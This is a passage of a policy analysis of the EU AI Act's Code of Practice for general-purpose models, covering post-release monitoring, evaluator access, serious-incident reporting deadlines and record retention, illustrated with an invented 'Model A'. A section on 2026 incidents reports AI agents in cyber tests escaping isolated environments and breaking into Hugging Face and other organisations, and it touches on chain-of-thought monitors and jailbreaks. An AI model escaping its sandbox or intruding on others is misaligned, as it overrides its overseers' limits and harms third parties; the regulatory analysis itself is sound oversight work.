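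Large developers also had similar documents before the Code took effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched measures in the Code's third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents. Such a passage doesn't prove that the company follows its policy, but it does give the company existing text to work from. One Framework may also be usable in more than one jurisdiction. METR based its sample Framework mainly on the Code, but also drew on SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law.

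Trade secrets are a more serious concern, though how serious depends on who receives the information. Mondaq's *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* warns that the instructions that providers of high-risk systems give their customers may expose proprietary methods and datasets. The same concern applies to Annex XII, since a downstream company may also be a competitor. However, these companies do not receive the most revealing figures in the form.

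The AI Office receives far more sensitive material. A description of a new architecture could be worth a great deal to a rival, and an account of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker. The office will be an attractive target for spies because it will hold such documents from several leading developers. This is a good reason to demand strong security from the Commission, but not to send the office less, because the office cannot judge a safeguard without knowing how it fails.

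Companies can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that claims of trade secrecy make the Act harder to enforce, despite the protections in Article 78. The rules for proceedings partly address this: the Commission can require a company to justify its claims document by document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. These rules don't help researchers who want to read a Model Report when there are no proceedings.

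The AI Office should receive the annual Framework assessment automatically and ask for larger samples whenever a decision is close, but it also needs enough technical staff to read what it already gets. Without them, longer reports would mostly make it easier for companies to hide bad news. The chairs who drafted the chapter warned in 2025 that the office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

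The case for telling the public more is stronger. Model A's developer could publish its cyber result in one line: a score of 48%, a margin of 10 points and a tier that begins at 60%. Outside researchers could then question the margin and compare the tier with those of other companies, while competitors would learn almost nothing about how the developer trained the model. Criminals might use such figures to choose the most capable model, but they can already try several models. The Code would be better if it required companies to publish these figures for all four specified risks, whether or not they considered publication necessary.

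## Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents

A Model Report describes a model as its developer understood it at release. After that, users find new uses for the model, attackers try to get around its safeguards, and other companies connect it to systems the developer has never seen. The AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. Recital 114 also mentions monitoring after release, but the detailed rules for it are in Measure 3.5 of the Code, so they bind only signatories.

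### What a signatory must watch

Post-market monitoring lasts from the day a model goes on the market until the signatory retires it. The signatory gathers information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects to judge whether any systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It must also use its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier.

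The European Commission's text gives eleven examples of methods, which a signatory must consider but need not all adopt. Some rely on reports from other people, through feedback forms, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). With others, the company gathers the information itself. It can search known malware, software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use the model, keep privacy-preserving logs, or follow up breaches of its terms of use. It can also examine material outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought.

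If Model A runs on its developer's servers, the logs will probably be the best source of information about how it is used. If people can download it, the developer sees almost none of that use and has to rely on malware samples, forums and reports from others.

Even with complete logs, serious misuse can be hard to find. Suppose Model A handles a million tasks a day, and ten of them are serious attempts at a cyber-attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other tasks will still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters similarly notes that a chain-of-thought monitor that can detect bad behaviour in one record may not raise useful alarms across millions of them.

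### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model after release. This is separate from the external testing before release. For each systemic risk, the access covers:

- the most capable version on the market
- the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse requests
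- the chains of thought of both versions, if available

Free access matters to a university group. If each of Model A's 200 simulated attacks cost USD 5 to run, running the whole set ten times would cost USD 10,000.

Testing the version with the fewest safeguards shows what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that nobody has found yet, but it is also the version criminals would most want. The Code therefore lets a signatory apply different selection criteria and security measures to each kind of access, and choose fewer evaluators for the more dangerous kinds. Evaluators might work on the company's premises or on hardware it supplies. The signatory must publish its selection criteria, but the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate, and a company could set criteria that few critics would meet.

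The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without express permission. It also promises not to retaliate against them, either legally (by suing them, for example) or technically (by closing their accounts), for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission
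- intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law
- intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If an evaluator tells Model A's developer about a new jailbreak on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer can normally delay publication until 12 April, counting only weekends as non-working days. It could ask for longer if it could not block the jailbreak and publication would materially increase the risk.

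The protection covers evaluators with this special access, so a hobbyist who finds the same jailbreak through an ordinary account may not benefit from it. The public-safety condition is also awkward for professional testers of dangerous capabilities, who would be wise to agree on the limits of their work in writing beforehand.

### Findings that force a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6, anything that materially undermines the justification in a Model Report requires a new full risk assessment as well as an updated report. For Model A, the grounds could include:

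| Ground in the Code | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| A condition named in the Model Report comes true | Someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the cyber safeguards |
| The model changes materially | More computing power per answer lets it complete longer attacks |
| Its use or integration changes materially | Electricity companies connect it to their control rooms |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs with this model or a similar one | A competitor's agent breaks into a company during a test |
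| Outside developments undermine the assessment | Researchers find a much better elicitation method |

The fourth ground includes near misses, which are situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It also covers "similar" models, which can belong to another company, so a signatory has to consider accidents involving competitors' similar models. The same events may also require it to reassess its whole Framework before the annual date if they suggest that the risks from one of its own models are unacceptable.

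The Code sets no fixed deadline for completing the update. One would be hard to set because rerunning a single test might take a day, while repeating an expert study might take several months. Even before the update is complete, Commitment 4 requires the signatory to restrict or withdraw the model if the risk has become unacceptable.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

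- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on them, but only for high-risk AI systems, and the draft expressly does not address the separate duty in Article 55(1)(c). Model providers can still use it to gauge the Commission's thinking. For example, according to A&O Shearman, the draft treats an infringement of fundamental rights as reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights on a large scale. On that reading, a single biased hiring decision would not be reportable, but biased software used by hundreds of employers might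 be.

The Code adapts the definition to models by covering cases where the involvement of the signatory's model led to the harm, directly or indirectly, even if the model did not malfunction. For example, if criminals use a model that works exactly as built and someone dies as a result, its developer must report the incident.

The Code also adds a category that Article 3(49) of the Act lacks: serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyber-attacks, theft of a model's parameters, and a model copying its own parameters. Many breaches would also fit the Act's definition because they damage property or expose personal data. But if a thief copied Model A's parameters and did nothing with them for a year, the Code would require a report within days, even though it is doubtful that anything on the Act's list would have happened. The Code's glossary adds to the uncertainty, since it says the Act's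 definition prevails if the two conflict. A signatory could argue that it therefore didn't have to report the theft, but the argument would be weak because it has agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. A company that has not signed could make the argument more easily.

Near misses alone do not require an incident report. The signatory includes them in a report only when they form part of a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident. This is a weakness, because near misses can alert a regulator to risks before they cause serious harm.

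### The reporting limits

The Act requires reports "without undue delay". For signatories, Commitment 9 turns this into fixed limits, from which they may depart only in exceptional circumstances:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
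| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. The provider must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot postpone the report until an investigation is complete.

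When an event falls into several categories, it is safest to follow the shortest reporting deadline. In the hospital scenario, a cyber-attack carried out with Model A's help that shut down several hospitals for a week would be a serious breach, which has a five-day deadline. The two-day deadline would apply only if the disruption was both serious and irreversible. This threshold is odd for the most urgent category, because it may not be clear in the first two days whether the damage is permanent.

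The first report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It covers the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the material showing its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company lacks any of this information, it records the gap and files anyway. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the reporting form that the Commission published on 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

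While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. It adds a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. For Model A, a breach in 2028 might run as follows:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 3 March 2028 | The developer learns that Model A was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach |
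| 8 March | Last day for the first report |
| 5 April | Last day for the next report, if the first was filed on 8 March |
| 30 April | The incident is resolved |
| 29 June | Last day for the final report |

The Code sets these limits in "days" but uses "business days" elsewhere, so weekends should count. Five business days would have given the developer until 10 March. If it filed its first report early, on 6 March, the next would be due by 3 April.

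An incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Banning the attacker's account would not be enough if the same jailbreak still worked for other users. The company itself decides whether an incident is resolved, but the AI Office can question that decision each time it receives a four-weekly report.

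### The 2026 incidents with AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyber-attacks, in an isolated environment and with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full abilities. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents began getting around the isolation and reaching the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to solve the test tasks, they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did much of the work and which OpenAI did not intend to release.

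Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

This looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. The duty to report already applied, although the AI Office could not yet impose fines for breaching it.

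According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and on-call staff let an evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June. These warnings came before the intrusion, so they can't have started the reporting period for it. But the June alert concerned agents moving around OpenAI's own network. If that was a serious breach in itself, a separate report would have been due by 2 July. If it was only a near miss, OpenAI had no incident to report, but it had reason to review its risk assessment for any released model involved.

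The Code doesn't specify whose awareness counts. An engineer may understand an alert days before anyone in management hears about it. Counting the engineer's knowledge would make sense, since otherwise a company would gain time by communicating badly.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the Act covers an incident during testing. Küsters thinks this one is probably exempt because the Act excludes activity before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, responds that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The best argument for a duty to report is that a released model was involved, and that argument would not apply if an unreleased model had acted alone. Commitment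 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development, but that phrase is hard to apply to a model its developer never means to release.

An incident may be reportable even if the harm occurs outside the EU. Article 3(49) and Article 55(1)(c) do not require the harm to occur there, and neither do the Code's reporting limits. The link to the EU is that the provider placed the model on the EU market. An attack on a company in Brazil could therefore be reportable, and the AI Office would have good reason to want the report, because another attack involving the same model could hit a company in Belgium. The exception is the fundamental-rights category, which applies only to obligations under EU law. A provider might also argue that harm elsewhere is not covered because the whole chapter concerns risks at EU level, but on that reading the AI Office would receive no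 warning until the harm reached Europe.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The five-day limit would seem to apply here too, but the deadline depends on when Anthropic discovered each breach.

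A third case was clearly linked to the EU. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German developers' wiki as a message board, and some tested its security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The activity was a large-scale nuisance, but it is less clear that it caused *serious* harm of a kind the Act lists.

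What the public knows about reports to the AI Office is patchy:

- **Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests.** Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July, comfortably within five days of 20 July. The officials did not specify whether these notices contained everything a first report requires.
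- **The German wiki.** The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesman would not say when, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly treats the timing as the main question.
- **"RubyGems".** OpenAI had filed no formal report on this security incident when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* appeared in September, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The headline treats this as a failure to follow the rules. The article is more careful, since the Act does not make clear how grave an incident must be.

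No full report to the AI Office on any of these incidents appears to be public, and the Code does not require publication. Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI or Anthropic met the limits.

Even so, the EU's rules are stricter than most. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine newer laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four incident categories in those laws require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that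 the Hugging Face intrusion clearly met any of them.

Arnold and Llerena would prefer reporting to depend on how much the authorities can learn about the risks from an event, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The Code could adopt this approach for near misses without much extra work. The AI Office would have learned from a short quarterly list of near misses in early July that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their test environment. Arnold and Llerena also suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later, so that staff can concentrate on containing the damage. The Code's staged reports already work roughly this way.

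### Tracing harm through other companies' products

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that built the model also ran it. Most harm from a widely used model would be harder to trace. Suppose a firm builds a health app on Model A, and a user dies after following its advice. The family knows about the death but perhaps not which model the app uses. The firm knows what instructions its app added to the user's question. Model A's developer may have a log of the conversation but not know who the user was or what happened next.

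The ten-day limit starts only when the developer learns of its model's involvement. If the firm investigates for six weeks before telling the developer, a report could reach the AI Office 52 days after the death and still be on time. A developer that monitors badly may find out even later, which would push its deadline back further.

Statistics will rarely reveal the problem either. If 400 of the app's users would normally die of heart disease in a year, chance alone moves that number up or down by about 20, so 20 extra deaths from bad advice would look like normal variation. To find them, someone would have to compare individual conversations with medical records, which the developer usually has no right to see.

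Under the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly", the fact that the app's own instructions contributed to the error does not exempt Model A's developer from the duty to report. In practice, though, it is hard to decide how far indirect causes extend. The app may send some questions to a competitor's model, or a doctor may have seen the advice and failed to correct it. A threshold of "reasonable likelihood" is sensible here, although the Code does not specify how likely that is.

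Commitment 9 partly compensates by requiring signatories to look for incidents themselves. They must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also help users and downstream companies report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the signatory or the authorities. If the product is a high-risk AI system, its provider has a separate duty under Article 73 to report serious incidents to national authorities, so the same incident could be reported twice.

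A downstream company that suspects the model's developer of breaking Articles 53 to 55 can complain to the Commission, and people with inside knowledge can use an anonymous whistleblower tool. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool does not accept complaints about those articles. The app user's family therefore could not use it to complain that Model A's developer had failed to report the death.

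Contracts could close some of the gap. Model A's developer could require business customers to report suspected incidents within 48 hours and to record which version of the model produced each answer. The Code encourages agreements to share information but doesn't require these terms. Such terms would also be hard to enforce against someone who downloaded the model without contacting its developer.

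## How long records must be kept, and why

The AI Office might ask in 2034 why Model A's developer chose a 10-point safety margin in December 2026. Many of the people who made that choice will have left by then, so the answer will depend on the records the company has kept. The Code sets minimum retention periods for most of the records it requires. For general-purpose models, the AI Act sets a minimum period only for the EU representatives of foreign providers.

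| What to keep | Rule | How long | Counted from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier versions of the Model Documentation | Code, Transparency chapter, Measure 1.1 | 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| Descriptions of the architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and safeguards | Code, Safety and Security chapter, Measure 10.1 | At least 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
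| Information gathered about serious incidents | Code, Safety and Security chapter, Measure 9.4 | At least 5 years | The date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later |
| The representative's copy of the technical documentation | Act, Article 54(3)(b) | 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| The provider's own technical documentation | Act, Article 53(1)(a) | No period | – |
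| The provider's own incident records | Act, Article 55(1)(c) | No period | – |

The Code's retention periods bind only companies that signed the relevant chapter, so xAI has agreed to the periods in the second and third rows but not the one in the first.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 53, in the European Commission's copy with the July 2026 amendments, requires a provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date, but sets no retention period. The provider must be able to hand over the documentation on request, so in practice it has to keep it while the model is on the market. It is unclear whether a company that has not signed the Code must keep it after that.

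Article 54 requires a non-EU provider to appoint a representative before release. In the 2024 text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation and the provider's contact details available to the authorities for ten years. The representative must also verify that the provider has met its obligations under Article 53 and, where applicable, Article 55. Friedl (2025) points out that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents, but the ten-year rule covers only the technical documentation among them.

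If a company in San Francisco and one in Paris both refuse to sign the Code, the American company's representative must keep the company's documentation for ten years, but the law sets no period for the French company. The legislators probably assumed that a provider would keep whatever its representative had to keep, but they did not write that into the law.

The representative's mandate can also end while the copy must still be kept. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and inform the AI Office, and Article 54 does not specify who then takes over the copy. A careful provider would settle this in the mandate.

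### Do the ten years cover key decisions?

Measure 10.1 lists four kinds of description, then requires the signatory to retain "documentation" for at least ten years. After that, it requires the signatory to "keep track of" its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. It is unclear whether the ten-year minimum also applies to records of these decisions and reasons. This uncertainty affects the AI Office's question about the safety margin.

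On a narrow reading, the ten-year retention duty does not cover the second group of records, because the retention sentence comes first and the Code lets companies keep these records in different places until the AI Office asks for them. On a broad reading, the duty does cover them, because these records are meant to prove that the company followed the Code, which they cannot do if they have been deleted. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) takes the broad view, describing the duty as covering "safety and risk management activities" in general, but it is a plain-language summary and doesn't discuss which reading is right.

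The broad reading seems better. Under a recital in the European Commission's text, signatories are to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, and the reasons for a close decision are often more useful than the test score. The Model Report reduces the problem because the AI Office already has a copy, which includes the official justification. But the report would not necessarily include an email in which the chief risk officer argued for a 15-point margin.

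Neither retention clause in the chapter mentions the Framework or the Model Report. But much of the content of those documents also falls under the four descriptions, so a signatory should keep every version of both for ten years.

### Ten years from release, not from withdrawal

Digital Policy Alert's entry on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a retention period of ten years after a model's withdrawal from the market. That is accurate for the draft, but the final Code counts from the day the provider places the model on the market. People who count from withdrawal under the final Code have probably taken the rule from the draft.

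The ten years start when a model is released in the EU, even if it was released elsewhere first. The form in the third draft has separate boxes for the date of first release anywhere and the date of release in the EU. If Model A's developer launched it in the United States in November 2026, the ten years would still start on its EU release date, 15 January 2027.

The change of starting point can make a large difference:

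| Model A leaves the market on | Final Code: keep until at least | Third draft: keep until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 June 2030 | 15 January 2037 | 30 June 2040 |
| 15 January 2039 | 15 January 2037 | 15 January 2049 |

In the second case, the developer could delete the earliest documentation two years before it retires the model. The developer would still have to keep an up-to-date version, but it could no longer show what it had told the authorities in 2027.

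The final rule does have the advantage that everyone knows the end date from the first day. A withdrawal date is hard to establish for a model that people can download, because others may keep distributing copies after the developer takes down its own. A better rule would require records until ten years after release or some shorter time after the developer stops offering the model, whichever is later.

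### Model A's records, from 2027 to 2042

The developer must keep Model A's ten-year records until at least 15 January 2037. If the final report, filed on 29 June 2028, is the last document in the 2028 incident file, the developer must keep that file until at least 29 June 2033.

Measure 9.4 could mean that the five-year period runs separately for each document, in which case the developer could delete the first report, dated 8 March 2028, more than three months before the last. Deleting it early would gain little, and the final report is harder to understand without the ones it corrects, so the developer should keep the whole file until the last document's period ends. Before deleting anything in 2033, it should also check whether Measure 10.1 covers any of the same material, because a description of the safeguard that failed may fall under that measure and have to be kept until 2037.

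The "whichever is later" rule requires a company to keep records for longer when it discovers an incident late. If a thief copied Model A's parameters in 2028 and the developer noticed only in 2031, it would have to keep the documents it wrote in 2031 until 2036. The Code does not specify whether the date of an incident lasting several weeks is its first day or its last, so it is safer to use the last.

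Suppose another serious incident occurs on 10 October 2036 and the developer writes the last document about it on 20 February 2037. The developer must keep that file until at least 20 February 2042, about five years after the ten-year records expire. Any incident document dated after 15 January 2032 must be kept longer than the ten-year records.

To find the root cause, investigators may need the cyber evaluations from December 2026, which the developer may delete on schedule in January 2037 while the investigation is still open. Copying the relevant evaluations into the incident file solves this problem, because they then count as information gathered about the incident and the five-year rule applies to them.

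### A version released in year nine

Suppose the developer releases a fine-tuned version of Model A on 15 January 2036, nine years after the first release. Because the Commission treats later versions as part of the same model's lifecycle, the new version does not obviously restart the ten-year retention period.

For the Model Documentation, the wording is fairly clear. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, expressly mentions updated versions of the same model, yet still ends the period ten years after the provider placed "the model" on the market. When the developer updates the documentation for the 2036 version, it needs to keep the text it replaces for only one more year. (Read literally, the ten years apply only to *previous* versions of the documentation. The current one has no stated period, although Measure 1.3 requires the company to retain documented information as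 evidence of compliance.)

The Safety and Security chapter is less clear. In its glossary, "model" refers to the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". A strict reader could therefore count ten years from the release of the 2036 version and keep that version's evaluations until 15 January 2046. But the Act defines placing on the market as *first* making a model available, and its definitions prevail over the Code's. The glossary also normally treats the versions that create a model's risks as a group, and refers to a single version only for comparisons between models.

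The earlier date, 2037, is therefore the more natural reading, but it means the developer could delete the 2036 version's evaluations after a year, even though that version may be much more dangerous than the original. A sensible company would restart the ten-year period whenever a change is large enough to require a new full risk assessment.

Other companies' records may also outlast Model A's. If a recruitment software firm puts a high-risk system built on Model A on the market in January 2036, it must keep its own technical documentation until January 2046. The same end date applies to a signatory that modifies Model A heavily enough to become the provider of a new model and releases it that month. The signatory's documentation covers only the modification, so its changes could remain on record for nine years after the records of the original model are gone.

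### The reasons the Code gives

The final Code gives reasons for keeping records, but not for keeping them for five or ten years. Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter describes the documentation as "evidence of compliance". Similarly, the records kept under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter allow the AI Office to check on request that a signatory has followed that chapter.

Recital (j) comes closest to a fuller explanation. It says that a company can't wait until after a serious incident to start tracking information, because the relevant facts are often dispersed and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. This is a good argument for setting up records early, but it doesn't favor a retention period of twenty years over one of two.

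The drafts give no reason for the retention periods either. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to keep incident documentation for at least 12 months, a fifth of the final period. It also described the Model Documentation as evidence to retain, but set no period. The chairs wrote that explaining their reasoning was a central priority, but their note on the incident rules covers definitions, the reporting process and near misses, and does not mention the 12-month period. The introduction to the third draft's transparency section explains the new form and the confidentiality rules, but not the ten-year period.

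### Which other reasons fit

Product law is the most convincing explanation for the ten-year period. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as a "product safety type of legislation", and ten years is a common period in that field. Toy makers, for instance, must keep their technical documentation for ten years after placing a toy on the market.

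The Act uses the same period for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 18 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 18*), providers must keep the technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. Article 54 sets the same period for representatives. The drafters moved the Code's starting point from withdrawal to release, probably to bring it into line with both articles.

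EU product law, however, generally treats each item as placed on the market separately, so a toy sold in 2036 has its own ten-year period even if its design dates from 2027. A provider places a model on the market only once. The Code borrows the ten-year period without the item-by-item treatment, so it gives less protection to a model that stays on sale for a long time than product law gives to a long-running line of toys.

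Article 18 also requires member states to decide how the documents will remain available if a provider or its representative goes bankrupt or closes. The rules for models in Articles 53 and 54 have no equivalent. If Model A's developer failed in 2030, the AI Office would still have the Framework and the Model Report, and a non-EU developer's representative might have the technical documentation. The more detailed Measure 10.1 records could be lost unless the AI Office had already asked for them.

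**Compensation claims.** The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, so it should apply to Model A. An injured person generally has to sue within ten years of the product going on the market, which for Model A means by 15 January 2037. The Code's retention period is the same, but probably by coincidence or because EU lawmakers tend to choose ten years. The Code's records are for the AI Office, not for people seeking compensation. A retention rule designed for court cases would also run somewhat longer, so that the records still existed when a claim filed in the final week was heard.

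The Code also does not follow the directive's exceptions. For personal injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years, which for Model A would mean January 2052. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period. The directive therefore does little to explain the Code's periods, but it gives developers a strong practical reason to keep records for longer. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it fails to do so, they presume that its product was defective unless it proves otherwise.

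The five-year retention period for incident records may have been influenced by the Digital Services Act, which gives the Commission five years to impose fines, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. A regulator has little use for records of conduct it can no longer punish. Article 101 of the AI Act, which empowers the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models, does not itself set a time limit. The limit in the Digital Services Act does not explain the ten-year rule, which starts at release whether or not anyone has broken the law.

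Some harm takes years to appear. People may become dependent on a companion app gradually, and criminals may wait before using a stolen model. Slow harm is a good reason to keep records for a long time, but it doesn't explain the final text well. If the drafters had been thinking mainly of slow harm, they would have had reason to keep the third draft's starting point, because people can go on using a model, and being harmed by it, until it is withdrawn and even afterwards.

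No comparable explanation exists for keeping incident records only half as long as routine ones, even though investigators would probably learn more from a file on a real failure than from an old test result. The drafters may have wanted to limit how long companies store information about victims and users, since Measure 9.4 is expressly subject to other EU law. This is a guess, but the concern would be reasonable.

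### Personal data in old files

An incident file may contain conversations, names and medical details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data that identifies people for no longer than the purpose of the data requires. A requirement to keep records for at least five or ten years can conflict with that limit.

The GDPR prevails over the Code, because a voluntary code cannot override a regulation. Measure 9.4, on incidents, applies "without prejudice to" other EU law, and companies may redact their incident reports as far as that law requires. Measure 10.1 has no such wording, but its records are mostly technical and should rarely need to identify anyone.

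The Code's voluntary status also makes it harder to justify keeping personal data. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data when a legal obligation makes it necessary, but a promise in a voluntary code is not a legal obligation. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to document serious incidents but sets no retention period. A signatory that wants to keep identifiable data for the full five years would therefore probably have to show a legitimate interest in doing so and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Health data needs a further justification. Including the five-year period in the Act itself would remove most of this uncertainty.

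Suppose a user of the health app built on Model A falls seriously ill in 2028 after following its advice, and in 2030 asks the developer to erase her data. The developer can learn from the incident without knowing who she is, so it could delete her contact details and keep the model version, the failed safeguard and her question with anything that identifies her removed. The GDPR does not cover properly anonymous information. If she were suing the developer, it could also keep the identifiable data it needed for its defence.

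A company can much more easily remove personal details and keep the technical analysis if it separates identities from that analysis when it opens the file. This will not always work, because a question that mentions a rare disease and a small town may identify the user without her name, and removing those details could make the model's answer impossible to understand. In such cases the company may have to keep a paraphrase and accept weaker evidence.

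### Sensitive files, and evidence nobody has to keep

Old safety records can help attackers. A root cause analysis includes the inputs that led to the harm, which may be a working jailbreak. A biology evaluation may contain dangerous technical advice. The material can stay dangerous after the model is retired, because the same jailbreak may work on its successors.

Model A's developer might securely delete the parameters in 2030, which ends its security commitment under the Code, but keep the evaluation records for another seven years. Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter requires developers to protect the Model Documentation against unintended alterations, which is a narrower aim than preventing theft. The developer should encrypt the most sensitive records, store them offline, and limit access to a few people. It also needs to keep the decryption keys and any software required to read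 the files.

Storage itself is cheap. At an assumed price of USD 0.02 per gigabyte per month, one copy of Model A's 200 gigabytes of parameters would cost:

200 × 0.02 × 120 months = USD 480 for ten years

Written records take up far less space, and storing them costs less than paying people to organise the files, remove personal data and find the right document when the AI Office asks for it. That work could be a burden for a small company, but none of the retention clauses sets a shorter period for smaller companies.

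Cost therefore does not explain why the Code sets no retention period for the parameters. Without them, the AI Office can read that Model A completed 96 of 200 simulated attacks in December 2026, but nobody can repeat the test, although the Code requires it to be reproducible. However, each stored copy could be stolen. For the most capable models, a reasonable compromise would be to keep one encrypted offline copy for a few years after withdrawal.

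Similarly, Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of each evaluation, including its results, but does not clearly cover the raw transcripts, which are the full record of what the model did. Someone reading only the description might never learn that a crashed practice network had spoiled some of the attack exercises.

The most serious gap concerns the logs of ordinary use. The five-year period covers information a company has gathered about serious incidents, but it does not clearly apply to a conversation that nobody has yet connected with one. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, and the app company investigates the death of the health app's user for six weeks before contacting the developer, the conversation will already be gone. Recital (j) warns of this kind of loss, but none of the retention clauses prevents it.

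The Act is stricter with high-risk AI systems, whose providers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. At a million tasks a day and 10 kilobytes per log, six months of Model A's logs would take up about 1.8 terabytes and cost roughly USD 37 a month to store at the same assumed price. Logs of long agent tasks might need a hundred times as much space, but a company of this size could still afford to store them. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, because the logs would include millions of conversations that have nothing to do with any incident. A six-month minimum with strict access controls would still be better than leaving the period entirely to each company.

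## Application and enforcement since August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine them or compel them to answer questions until 2 August 2026, so the AI Office had to rely on persuasion for the first year.

### A year without fines

During that year the AI Office held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models. The providers supplied information and discussed with the office how to improve their work on systemic risks. The office considers these talks its preferred tool and planned to intensify them after August 2026.

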